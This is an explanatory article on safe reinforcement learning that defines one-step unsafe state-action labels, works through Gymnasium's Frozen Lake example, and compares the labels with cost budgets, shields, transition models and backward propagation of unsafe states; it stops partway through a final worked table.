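# Specifying unsafe state-action pairs in reinforcement learning without a transition model

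## What does it mean to label a state-action pair unsafe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent is usually a program that controls a game character, a robot or some other system. Its errors can cause serious damage. For example, a four-legged robot learning to run as fast as possible might fall and be too damaged to try again (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*). Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train and run agents without such accidents.

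One of the simplest tools in the field is a table of zeros and ones. For each state and each action available in it, the table holds a 1 if the action might lead to harm at the next step and a 0 if it cannot. The agent then avoids the actions marked 1. The table doesn't show the agent how to do the task, and it contains much less information than a full description of how the environment behaves. Defining precisely what a 1 means requires a few standard concepts, which are introduced first.

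### States, actions and a frozen lake

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Full definitions add a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

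A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

A very small MDP is enough to show all of this at work. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* is a practice environment in a widely used software library. A player has to cross a frozen lake from a start tile (S) to a goal tile (G), over ice (F) and around holes (H). The default map has four rows of four tiles, numbered row by row from 0:

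```
 0 S    1 F    2 F    3 F
 4 F    5 H    6 F    7 H
 8 F    9 F   10 F   11 H
12 H   13 F   14 F   15 G
```

The states are the sixteen tiles, and the actions are left, down, right and up. A move against the edge of the map leaves the player in place. An episode ends when the player reaches the goal, moves into a hole, or has taken 100 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Every other move earns 0, whether the player falls into a hole or takes an ordinary step on the ice. An agent that learns from this reward therefore has a reason to avoid holes only because a fall ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal.

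The ice is slippery unless the user turns the setting off. By default in Gymnasium, the player moves in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. A player who chooses left may therefore go left, up or down, but never right. The user can change the success rate. If it is 3/4, a player who chooses up goes up with that probability and slips left or right with probability 1/8 each.

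The transition model is the complete table of these probabilities for every state and action. For example, with the default slip, the action left on tile 1 leads to tile 0 with probability 1/3 (the intended move), back to tile 1 with probability 1/3 (a slip upward against the edge) and to tile 5 with probability 1/3 (a slip downward into a hole). The successor set of a state-action pair lists the states that follow it with probability above zero, but not the probabilities themselves. In this example, it is {0, 1, 5}.

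An unsafe state is one in which harm has already occurred. On the lake, the unsafe states are the four holes, tiles 5, 7, 11 and 12. Tile 6 lies between two holes, but it is not an unsafe state, because an agent standing on it has not yet come to harm. This usage is common. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines a system as safe if it starts outside a given unsafe set and never enters it.

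### The labelling function

Labeling a state-action pair unsafe warns the agent while it can still choose another action. Labeling only states is less helpful, because a signal that turns on when the agent is already in an unsafe state, such as a hole, comes one step too late. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method receives only this kind of signal, so they accept that the agent must fail a few times during training, since it has no other way to learn what failure is.

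Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, give the definition in its barest form, as the input to a method for retraining an agent on a new task without losing its safety on the old one. Let S_u be the set of unsafe states. The labelling function U takes a state and an action and returns

U(s, a) = 1 if P(s′ ∈ S_u | s, a) > 0, and U(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

In a finite MDP, U(s, a) = 1 exactly when the successor set of (s, a) contains at least one unsafe state. On the slippery lake, the pair (tile 1, left) has the successor set {0, 1, 5}. Tile 5 is a hole, so U(tile 1, left) = 1.

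A label of 0 means that the agent cannot be in an unsafe state at the next step, while a label of 1 means only that it could be, however unlikely or minor the harm. If the designer counts both scratches and crashes as unsafe, an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a scratch gets the same label as one that is certain to cause a crash.

The label U(s, a) also does not depend on the policy. It stays the same however the agent reached s and whatever it does afterwards. By contrast, the value functions used in much of reinforcement learning estimate what will happen if the agent takes an action now and then behaves in a particular way, so their values change when the later behaviour changes. The label does depend on the environment. If someone moves the holes, the labels have to be updated.

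Anisimov and colleagues build two sets from U. The safe action set of a state contains the actions without a mark:

A_safe(s) = {a : U(s, a) = 0}.

The safety-critical states are those in which at least one available action has a mark:

S_sc = {s : U(s, a) = 1 for some a}.

The agent can safely take any action outside S_sc, at least for one step, but its choice matters inside S_sc. Under their definition, a policy is safe if its most probable action belongs to the safe action set in every safety-critical state. They consider only the most probable action because they assume that the finished agent always takes it. An agent that samples its actions from π could still occasionally pick a marked action, even if its most probable action were unmarked in every state.

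### Counting the marked pairs

The four holes and the goal end the episode, so the agent never chooses an action there. That leaves 11 tiles with four actions each, or 44 pairs to label.

Suppose first that the ice is not slippery. Each pair then has a single successor, and a pair is marked only if its action moves the player straight into a hole. Tile 1 has a hole below it, so only down is marked. Tile 6 has holes to its left and right, so both of those actions are marked. Seven tiles have one hole beside them and tile 6 has two, which makes 7 + 2 = 9 marked pairs out of 44.

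With the slip on, an action can move the player in any direction except the opposite one, so an action is safe only if every neighbouring hole lies in that opposite direction. On tile 1, down can lead into the hole at tile 5, and left and right can slip into it. Up is safe because it can only take the player to tile 0 or tile 2, or leave them in place. Tile 1 therefore gets three marks instead of one. Tile 6 has holes on opposite sides, at tiles 5 and 7. Left can reach tile 5, right can reach tile 7, and up and down can slip into either, so all four actions are marked and the safe action set is empty. The other seven tiles next to a hole get three marks each, which brings the total to 7 × 3 + 4 = 25.

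| Tile | Neighbouring hole | Marked, no slip | Marked, with slip | Safe actions, with slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 14 | none | none | none | all four |
| 1 | below | down | left, down, right | up |
| 3 | below | down | left, down, right | up |
| 4 | right | right | up, right, down | left |
| 6 | left and right | left, right | all four | none |
| 8 | below | down | left, down, right | up |
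| 9 | above | up | left, up, right | down |
| 10 | right | right | up, right, down | left |
| 13 | left | left | up, left, down | right |
| Total | | 9 of 44 | 25 of 44 | 19 of 44 |

The same eight tiles are safety-critical in both versions of the lake, because they are the tiles next to a hole. Slipping leaves the player with fewer safe actions on those tiles. On tile 1, the player has three safe actions without slipping but only one with it, which is to move away from the hole and into the edge of the map. A player who takes only unmarked actions on slippery ice will often walk into the edge.

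### What "conservative" means

Anisimov and colleagues call their definition conservative because it allows no chance that the next state will be unsafe. That description is fair, but other authors use "conservative" to mean other things. Distinguishing these meanings matters because an objection to one kind of caution often does not apply to another.

The threshold in the definition of U determines how cautious the labels are. A designer could replace "above 0" with "above some tolerated risk". On the slippery lake, tolerating a risk of 1/3 at each step would remove 23 of the 25 unsafe labels. Only those for (tile 6, up) and (tile 6, down) would remain, because there the player slips into one hole or the other with probability 2/3. The actions left and right on the same tile head straight for a hole but carry a risk of only 1/3, so they would no longer be labeled unsafe. With a threshold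 of zero, all four actions on tile 6 get the label 1, even though up and down are twice as likely as left and right to put the player in a hole.

Caution can also enter when estimating the probabilities, by marking a pair as unsafe whenever there is doubt about the true values. For example, if an engineer has the map of the lake but does not know whether the ice is slippery, the prudent choice is to mark all 25 pairs. If the ice turns out not to be slippery, 16 of those marks are false alarms, meaning that the marked pairs are harmless. False alarms come from missing knowledge, because the definition of U, applied with correct knowledge, marks only pairs that can lead to harm.

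Bharadhwaj and colleagues use "conservative" in this second way. Their agent learns a safety critic, a function trained to overestimate how likely an action is to end in catastrophic failure. The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. In five simulated robot domains, this method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods.

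A shield is a mechanism that stops an agent from carrying out unsafe actions. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the unknown probabilities as if an adversary chose them, and it rules out a policy if any choice open to that adversary would lead to unsafe outcomes. The paper describes an earlier shield as sound but overly conservative, meaning that it keeps the agent safe but also blocks safe behaviour.

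The remaining kind of caution concerns how far ahead to look, and U covers only one step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) consider one-step constraints short-sighted for walking robots, because a scuffed foot may cause no immediate violation and still lead to a fall several steps later. Their critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. When they varied H, longer horizons caught more of the delayed failures, but the critics were harder to train and could become over-conservative when conditions differed from those in training. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of a horizon that is too short. A robot that looks two squares ahead avoids one vat of acid, then steps onto a conveyor belt because it cannot see that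 the belt ends in another vat.

These kinds of caution vary independently. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues uses pessimistic estimates and looks ahead to the end of the episode, but it tolerates a failure probability above zero. U tolerates no chance of failure but looks only one step ahead. A particular table of labels may also be pessimistic in its estimates, depending on how much its maker knew.

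### Marks and cost budgets

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning works with a number in place of a mark. A cost function c(s, a) assigns a cost to each state-action pair, and the agent has to maximise its reward while it keeps the total cost within a limit. An MDP with such costs and limits is a constrained MDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common versions of the constraint. One of the most popular bounds the expected total cost:

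maximise the expected total reward, subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the limit and γ now discounts the costs. Its popularity has a good technical reason. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into a single quantity, reward minus a multiple of cost, and adjust the multiple until the agent meets the limit.

The constraint limits only the expected cost, so it forbids no particular action. Suppose that falling into a hole on the slippery lake has a cost of 1 and that there is no discounting. A fall ends the episode, so there is at most one per episode, and the expected cost is the probability of a fall. With ξ = 0.05, one episode in twenty may end in a hole, and the agent may take that risk wherever it brings the most reward. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) makes the general point that even an optimal policy can satisfy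 a limit on expected cost while individual runs violate the underlying safety condition. It adds that the best value for the limit differs from task to task.

A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows how far individual runs can stray from the average. The agent has two actions. Left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and lets the agent choose again. Right ends the episode. If the total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode does exactly 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must not exceed 5, the best stationary policy (one that does not keep count of past damage) goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. This policy also does 5 units of damage on average, but the chance of six lefts in a row is (5/6)⁶, so about a third of episodes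 exceed the limit, some by a wide margin. Castellano and colleagues observe that such a policy can be optimal and still perform very poorly on safety when deployed.

The labelling function U fits a different constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, one that requires the cost to stay within the threshold at every step with probability 1. With U as the cost and a threshold of 0, this constraint forbids the agent from taking a marked action in any state it can reach.

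An ordinary cost budget differs from the unsafe label because it sets an allowance above zero, which lets an agent trade risk for reward. Averaging alone does not create this difference. Suppose a designer keeps the expected-cost constraint, uses U as the cost and sets the allowance ξ to 0. Because costs are never negative, their expected sum can be zero only if the agent has no chance of ever incurring one (as long as the discount factor is above zero). The averaged constraint is then equivalent to the step-by-step constraint, and Castellano and colleagues use this equivalence in one of their proofs.

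Anisimov and colleagues' definition of a safe policy is stricter than either constraint in one respect. It applies to every safety-critical state, including those the current policy never visits, while the constraints apply only to states the agent has some chance of reaching.

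## What must be known about the environment to write the labels?

The definition of U depends only on whether the transition probability P(s′ ∈ S_u | s, a) is above zero. It determines whether a label is correct, but does not specify how to find the label. This is compatible with what Anisimov and colleagues state, which is that their guarantee does not need full knowledge of the dynamics and that engineers can often list forbidden state-action pairs even when the dynamics are unknown.

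### How little the labels contain

The 4×4 lake has 44 state-action pairs to label, and each label is one bit. The transition model for the same pairs is much larger. It gives each pair a probability for each of the 16 tiles that might come next. These probabilities add up to 1, so 15 of them can vary freely, and the model has 44 × 15 = 660 free numbers.

Both counts assume no prior knowledge of how the lake works. An engineer who has the map and the rule for slipping needs only one more number, the success rate, to fill in the whole transition model. Writing the labels requires even less, only knowing whether the ice is slippery at all, because any success rate strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same 25 marks.

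In a finite MDP, the chance of harm is the sum of the probabilities of the individual unsafe states, so it is above zero exactly when the successor set

Succ(s, a) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0}

contains one of them. Two environments with the same successor sets and the same unsafe states have the same labels, however much their probabilities differ.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that finding the safe actions is a different and easier problem than finding the best one, because safety is a yes-or-no question. The simplest case in the paper is a row of slot machines, some of which can cause damage. A player who tolerates no damage can rule out a machine after one damaging pull, and never discards a safe machine by mistake. If a small rate of damage is tolerable, one damaging pull doesn't show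 that a machine exceeds the limit, so the player needs a statistical test to compare each machine's rate with it.

### A superset of the outcomes is enough

An engineer may not know the successor sets exactly either. Suppose that for each pair they have a set Ŝ(s, a) that contains every true successor and perhaps some other states as well. They mark the pair whenever Ŝ(s, a) contains an unsafe state. These labels are sound, meaning that they miss no truly unsafe pair. The proof takes three steps:

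1. If U(s, a) = 1, some unsafe state s′ belongs to Succ(s, a).
2. Every member of Succ(s, a) is also in Ŝ(s, a), so s′ is in Ŝ(s, a).
3. Ŝ(s, a) therefore contains an unsafe state, and the engineer marks the pair.

The reverse does not hold. If the only unsafe states in Ŝ(s, a) are ones that can't follow, the mark is a false alarm. Extra safe states don't affect the mark.

The slippery lake example shows how the drawbacks grow as the engineer knows less. Each row below makes a different assumption about where a move can take the player.

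| Assumed outcomes of a move | Set for (tile 1, left) | Marked pairs | Unsafe pairs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended move only | {0} | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| The intended move or a sideways slip | {0, 1, 5} | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Any neighbouring tile, or no movement | {0, 1, 2, 5} | 32 | 0 | 7 |
| Any tile on the map | all 16 | 44 | 0 | 19 |

Assuming that every move goes as intended leaves out real successors, so the proof doesn't apply and the labels miss 16 unsafe pairs. The other assumptions all give sound labels, but soundness isn't enough, since marking every pair unsafe is also sound. Assuming that a move can lead to any neighbouring tile gives only seven false alarms, but they fall on the moves directly away from a hole, which are the only safe actions on seven of the tiles. An agent next to a hole then has no permitted action.

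*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger version of the result that covers harm at any later step and agents that cannot observe their state directly. If a partial model includes every transition that the real environment allows, a shield that keeps the agent out of unsafe states in the model also does so in reality. The sentence introducing the theorem reverses this condition, requiring every transition in the model to be real, but the formal definition is correct. The direction matters because the labels above that consider only the intended move would satisfy the reversed condition.

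Carr and colleagues require the exact set of possible transitions if the shield must also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it can no longer reach the goal. Including a transition that cannot occur could make a dead end look like a route to the goal, though it does no harm when the only aim is to avoid holes.

When states are continuous, such as positions and speeds, engineers deliberately build models that predict a superset of the real system's possible outcomes. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents a systematic way to construct such models. A simpler approach is to divide the state space into cells. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) count cell B as a successor of cell A if some state in A can lead to some state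 in B. This gives a superset because the system is at only one point in A, and that point may not lead to every successor of A.

Their example shows that a superset can be much larger than necessary. A system moves in circles around a disc-shaped obstacle, so a state that starts outside the obstacle never enters it. But with a grid of 16 square cells, every cell contains some state that leads to an unsafe cell or to a cell already marked for that reason, so the marks spread until they cover the whole grid. Describing the same states by angle and radius makes the cell borders follow the circles, and the marks don't spread at all. Since the system is the same in both cases, all the extra marks come from the shape of the cells.

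### From labels to a full model

Successor sets give more information than the labels but less than the full transition model, and probability ranges fall between successor sets and the full model. In this table, each level of knowledge includes the one above it.

| Knowledge | Example for (tile 1, left) | What a designer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One-step labels | marked | block actions that may cause harm at the next step |
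| Transition graph | may lead to 0, 1 or 5 | write labels for any choice of unsafe states, and look further ahead |
| Probability intervals | leads to 5 with probability 0.2 to 0.5 | bound the risk of harm |
| Full transition model | leads to 0, 1 and 5 with probability 1/3 each | compute the exact risk and, given the rewards, the best policy |

Labels alone do not show which states an action can lead to. On the slippery lake, moving down from tile 2 is unmarked because it can only take the player to tile 1, 3 or 6. All four actions on tile 6 are marked. The table of labels shows which of these actions are marked, but not that moving down from tile 2 can lead to tile 6.

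The transition graph supplies that link. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a model at this level an *unknown MDP*. It keeps the states, the actions and the starting state of an ordinary MDP, but replaces the probabilities with a function that returns a set:

T_U(s, a) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0}.

The graph gives the same information as the successor set of every state-action pair, so the designer knows more than the term "unknown MDP" suggests. In the lake example, specifying the graph takes 44 × 16 = 704 yes-or-no answers, one for each combination of state-action pair and possible next tile, while the labels take 44.

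A designer may know which transitions are possible without knowing their probabilities. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) argue that precise models require large amounts of data or expert knowledge, while the limits of a system are often known. In one of their grid worlds, a move carries the agent one or two squares, depending on a slip with probability 0.1. To draw the graph, a designer needs to know that both distances are possible, but not how likely a slip is.

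The graph is enough to answer questions about certainty. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) studies agents that must reach a goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state. It shows that the set of situations from which this is possible depends on neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. But the graph can't be used to compare degrees of risk, such as the 2/3 chance of falling when the player chooses up on tile 6 and the 1/3 chance when they choose left.

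Probability intervals make such comparisons possible. An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines these models so that a transition either does not exist or has a lower bound above zero, and Brorholt and colleagues adopt the same rule. Writing such a model therefore requires already knowing the graph. In one of their estimators, a transition with no data gets an interval from 10⁻⁸ to 1, which says almost nothing beyond that the transition is possible. If a designer allowed a lower bound of zero, the interval would leave open whether the transition exists, and the superset argument would require treating it as possible.

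The intervals add a bound on risk. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action's chance of leading to an unsafe state is between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cautious shield. The one-step label is 1 under both figures, so the intervals don't help a designer who tolerates no risk to write U.

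Knowing the exact probabilities mainly improves the reward. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' test environments, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the final policy earned an average reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that started from the graph and used intervals estimated during training, a similar share of episodes was unsafe (3.9%), but the average reward was less than half as high, at 8.27. Without any shield, the average reward was 30.35, and 99.2% of episodes were unsafe.

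### Supersets from smoothness

Nobody can list the successors of every state when the states are continuous. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, derive supersets from a few known transitions and an assumption about smoothness. Their environments are deterministic, so each pair has a single outcome f(s, a), which the agent does not know until it has tried the action. They assume that the same action taken in similar states has similar results:

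d(f(s, a), f(s′, a)) ≤ L · d(s, s′),

where d measures distance. The number L, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how fast outcomes can change as the state changes.

Suppose that states are points on a line, that L = 1.5, and that an action at a known state led to 3.1. At a state 0.2 away, the outcome of the same action can differ by at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so it lies in [2.8, 3.4]. At a state 0.4 away, it can differ by at most 0.6, so it lies in [2.5, 3.7]. If everything from 3.5 upwards is hazardous, the designer marks only the pair at distance 0.4 as unsafe. Its true outcome may be harmless, but the designer can't rule out harm from what is known.

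More experience shrinks the sets. Suppose the agent also knows a state 0.2 away from that second state, where the action led to 2.9. This gives the range [2.6, 3.2]. The true outcome must lie in both ranges, so it lies in their overlap, which is again [2.6, 3.2]. The overlap does not include the hazard, so the designer can remove the mark. Bıyık and colleagues do this for all known transitions at once. They draw a ball around each known outcome, with a radius that grows with the distance between the states and between the actions. They then take the intersection of the balls, which contains the true outcome because every ball does.

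Overestimating L keeps the labels sound, but underestimating it can make them unsound. Suppose the true constant is 1.5. If the designer uses 3, the range at distance 0.2 widens to [2.5, 3.7], and the first pair is marked too. If the designer uses 0.5, the range at distance 0.4 narrows to [2.9, 3.3], and a pair that might reach the hazard goes unmarked.

Bıyık and colleagues use a stricter test than U, counting an action as safe only if the robot can get back to a region already known to be safe whatever the action's outcome. They tested the method on a simulated robot that jumps along a line. The ground grows muddier away from the centre, and at a distance of 9 the robot gets stuck permanently. A robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions, while one using their method steadily extended its safe region without getting stuck. However, this problem had only one dimension, and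 the number of states to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their guarantee also requires a deterministic environment and knowing the constants in advance.

The last condition matters most, because smoothness replaces a whole transition model with one or two numbers that somebody still has to supply. The assumption remains common. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also relies on a known Lipschitz constant, although there it limits how fast reward and safety vary from state to state, not how outcomes vary. The assumption is attractive because it allows a strong guarantee. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), Lipschitz conditions make it possible to rule out violations entirely from a finite number of samples, whereas weaker assumptions leave some probability of error.

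Estimating the constant puts part of that guarantee at risk. The method in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) slightly changes each component of the state in a model of the dynamics and measures how much the outcome changes, at each step. The estimate describes only the area close to the current state, so it can be too low if outcomes change faster a little further away. The paper leaves finding constants that hold everywhere to future work.

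### When noise has no limit

Random noise can make the labels useless even when the designer knows the dynamics perfectly. Suppose the next state is x′ = f(x, a) + w, where w is random. In a continuous space, any single next state usually has probability zero, so the label depends on whether the probability of landing anywhere in the unsafe region is above zero. The superset argument still applies. If a set is certain to contain the next state and includes no unsafe state, the label is 0.

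If the noise is Gaussian, the set of possible next states is the whole space. The density is above zero everywhere, so every region with positive volume has some chance of containing the next state. Suppose an action would lead to 3.1 without noise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A hazard that starts at 3.5 is eight standard deviations away, and the chance of reaching it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Because that chance isn't zero, the state-action pair is still marked unsafe, as it would be if the hazard started at 100. Every action in every state is therefore marked, and the table no longer helps the agent choose.

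These marks are all correct under a Gaussian model, so they are not false alarms. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes the same difficulty in control engineering, where methods built for bounded uncertainty generally do not apply to Gaussian disturbances because these have no absolute limit.

The usual fix is to assume that w is bounded. If w never exceeds 0.15 in either direction, the next state in the example lies in [2.95, 3.25] and the pair is no longer marked unsafe. This assumes that the limit holds in every state the agent may visit and that the designer knows it. If the noise is actually Gaussian, 0.15 is only three standard deviations, and the noise exceeds it about once in 370 steps. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance that it does so at least once is about 93%. Most of these cases would do no harm because the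 hazard is farther away, but a label of 0 would no longer rule out harm. A wider limit would be exceeded less often but would mark more pairs as unsafe.

Published safety guarantees depend on what is known about the disturbance. The safety theorem in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) assumes Gaussian noise cut off at a chosen number of standard deviations and requires accurate estimates of the noise's mean and spread. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) derives a bounded set from a Gaussian estimate of the disturbance. The bound is correct with a chosen probability at any single state, but this does not guarantee that it is correct at all states together with the same probability.

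Researchers disagree about how realistic bounded noise is. The 2017 framework's defence is that engineers commonly use Gaussians to describe quantities they know to be bounded, so the infinite tails are an artefact of the model. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that known bounds are uncommon in practice and lead to overly conservative behaviour, and gives the example of robots that estimate their own position from noisy sensors, where the errors may have no limit. Both points apply to a drone flying in wind. Gusts have a physical maximum, but if the drone must be safe against the strongest possible gust at every step, nearly every action may be marked unsafe, and a tighter limit taken from weather records could be wrong. A designer who accepts neither outcome has to tolerate some risk above zero, which means giving up U as defined.

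## Is it enough to look one step ahead?

A label of 0 means only that the action cannot cause harm at the next step. An agent that takes only actions labeled 0 has this guarantee at every step, and in some environments that keeps it safe forever. In others, it can still reach a state where every action is labeled unsafe, such as tile 6 of the slippery lake.

### When one step is enough

Suppose that every state outside the unsafe set S_u has at least one unmarked action. (A state that ends the episode harmlessly, such as the goal, counts as having one, because nothing happens after it.) An agent that starts outside S_u and takes only unmarked actions then never enters S_u. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

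1. At step 0, the agent is outside S_u.
2. Suppose that it is outside S_u at step t. Its state sₜ then has an unmarked action, and the agent takes one. Call it a.
3. Since U(sₜ, a) = 0, the probability that the next state is in S_u is zero. The agent is therefore outside S_u at step t + 1 as well.

The chance of harm is zero at each step, so it is also zero over any number of steps, whereas even a small risk per step would accumulate.

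Step 2 assumes that an unmarked action exists. An action is unmarked (label 0) exactly when all its successors lie outside S_u, so the proof assumes that all the states outside S_u together form a controlled invariant set, meaning a set in which the agent can always choose an action that is sure to keep it inside. This is a strong assumption about the environment. Careful labelling can't make it true, and a single state without an unmarked action makes it false. On the slippery lake, ten of the eleven tiles where the agent acts have an unmarked action, but tile 6 has none, so the proof fails.

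The assumption does hold on the lake without slipping, where even tile 6 has two safe actions, up and down. It also holds wherever the agent is always guaranteed to be able to stay put. Researchers often adopt it to simplify a problem. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) cites earlier work that assumes a known safe action in every state, and Anisimov and colleagues assume that every safety-critical state has a safe action.

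### Undamaged but unable to stop

Momentum is the most familiar reason the assumption fails. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle is still undamaged, but it can no longer avoid the wall by braking or steering. The region of inevitable collision is the set of all states from which the vehicle will collide whatever it does.

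LaValle's simplest example is a point of mass 1 that moves along a line under a force between −1 and 1. From speed v, it needs a distance of at least v²/2 to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Suppose that the point moves at speed 10 towards a wall 30 units away, and that it chooses a new force once per unit of time. It needs 50 units to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from the start, it will crash, but the one-step labels give no warning until just before the impact:

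| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed | One-step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | no action marked |
| 1 | 20.5 | 9 | no action marked |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | no action marked |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7 | every action marked |

At the first three times, even full acceleration is labeled 0 because the wall is more than one step away. All the labels in the table are correct. A system with no momentum doesn't have this problem because it can stop at once. LaValle notes that for such systems, the region of inevitable collision is no larger than the obstacles.

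In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) describe a similar case, in which a car has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer avoid doing so. They call the car's state *irrecoverable*. The mistake can also come well before the danger is visible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) describe a driver who accelerates towards a green light and then has too little room to stop when it turns red.

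Randomness can have the same effect as momentum. In one of Ascari and colleagues' test environments, an agent drives through a small grid city and can choose to stop at any time, but with probability 0.3 it repeats its previous action instead of the one it chose. An agent that has just moved next to a pedestrian may therefore move again in the same direction, even if it chooses to stop. Every action in that state gets the label 1, although the move that led there may have had the label 0.

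### Deleting states that have no way to stay safe

If the states outside S_u do not form a controlled invariant set, some smaller group of them may. The following algorithm finds the largest one:

1. Let W be the set of all states that are not unsafe.
2. Check each state s in W for an action whose successors all lie in W. Delete every state that has no such action.
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller W until a round deletes nothing.
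4. Mark every pair (s, a) that has a successor outside the final W.

The marks from step 4 are the propagated labels. In a finite environment the loop must end, because every round except the last deletes at least one state.

The surviving states are safe by the same induction as before, with W in place of the set of all states outside S_u. Each surviving state has an action that is sure to lead to a surviving state, so an agent that starts in W can stay there. From a state deleted in round k, every policy has some chance of causing harm within k steps. This is because the first round deletes states where every action can lead directly to harm, and each later round deletes states where every action can lead either to harm or to a state deleted earlier.

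LaValle illustrates the same backward reasoning with an aeroplane that flies into a cave full of winding corridors. If the plane cannot avoid a collision once it is inside, every state inside the cave belongs to the region of inevitable collision. So does every state outside the cave from which the plane cannot avoid entering it.

Xiong and colleagues define a version of the algorithm for episodes with a fixed number of steps, H. They call a state *potentially unsafe* if the agent is not in danger yet but has no action that completely rules out reaching an unsafe state later. Let B_h be the set of unsafe and potentially unsafe states at step h. The recursion starts at the end of the episode, with B_H = S_u, and works backwards:

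B_h = B_{h+1} ∪ {s : for every action a, Succ(s, a) contains a state in B_{h+1}}.

Each step back in time corresponds to one round of deletion. An action at step h is safe if none of its successors is in B_{h+1}. Time limits make a small difference, because a state may be harmless if the episode will end before the agent can reach danger.

Xiong and colleagues assume only that the starting state is outside B₁, not that every state has a safe action. They show that this assumption holds exactly when at least one policy never reaches an unsafe state, so no weaker assumption would be enough to avoid harm completely.

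But their agent does not know the successor sets in advance. It starts with an empty set for every pair, so every action looks safe, and adds each next state it observes. The estimated sets are always subsets of the true ones, whereas sound labels require supersets. Some harm during learning is therefore unavoidable, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that, with high probability, the total violation grows roughly in proportion to √(ST), where S is the number of states and T the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. They also prove a matching lower bound, which means no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

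### The slippery lake, round by round

The algorithm starts with tile 6 on the slippery lake and then works through most of the map. In each row, the third column shows the last unmarked action on the tile, and the fourth shows where that action can lead. The goal is tile 15.

| Round | Tile deleted | Last unmarked action | Possible next tiles | Marked pairs after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
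| Start | | | | 25 |
| 1 | 6 | none | | 29 |
| 2 | 10 | left | 6, 9, 14 | 33 |
| 3 | 9 | down | 8, 10, 13 | 35 |
| 4 | 8 | up | 4, 8, 9 | |
| 4 | 13 | right | 9, 13, 14 | 37 |
| 5 | 4 | left | 0, 4, 8 | |
| 5 | 14 | down | 13, 14, 15 | 40 |

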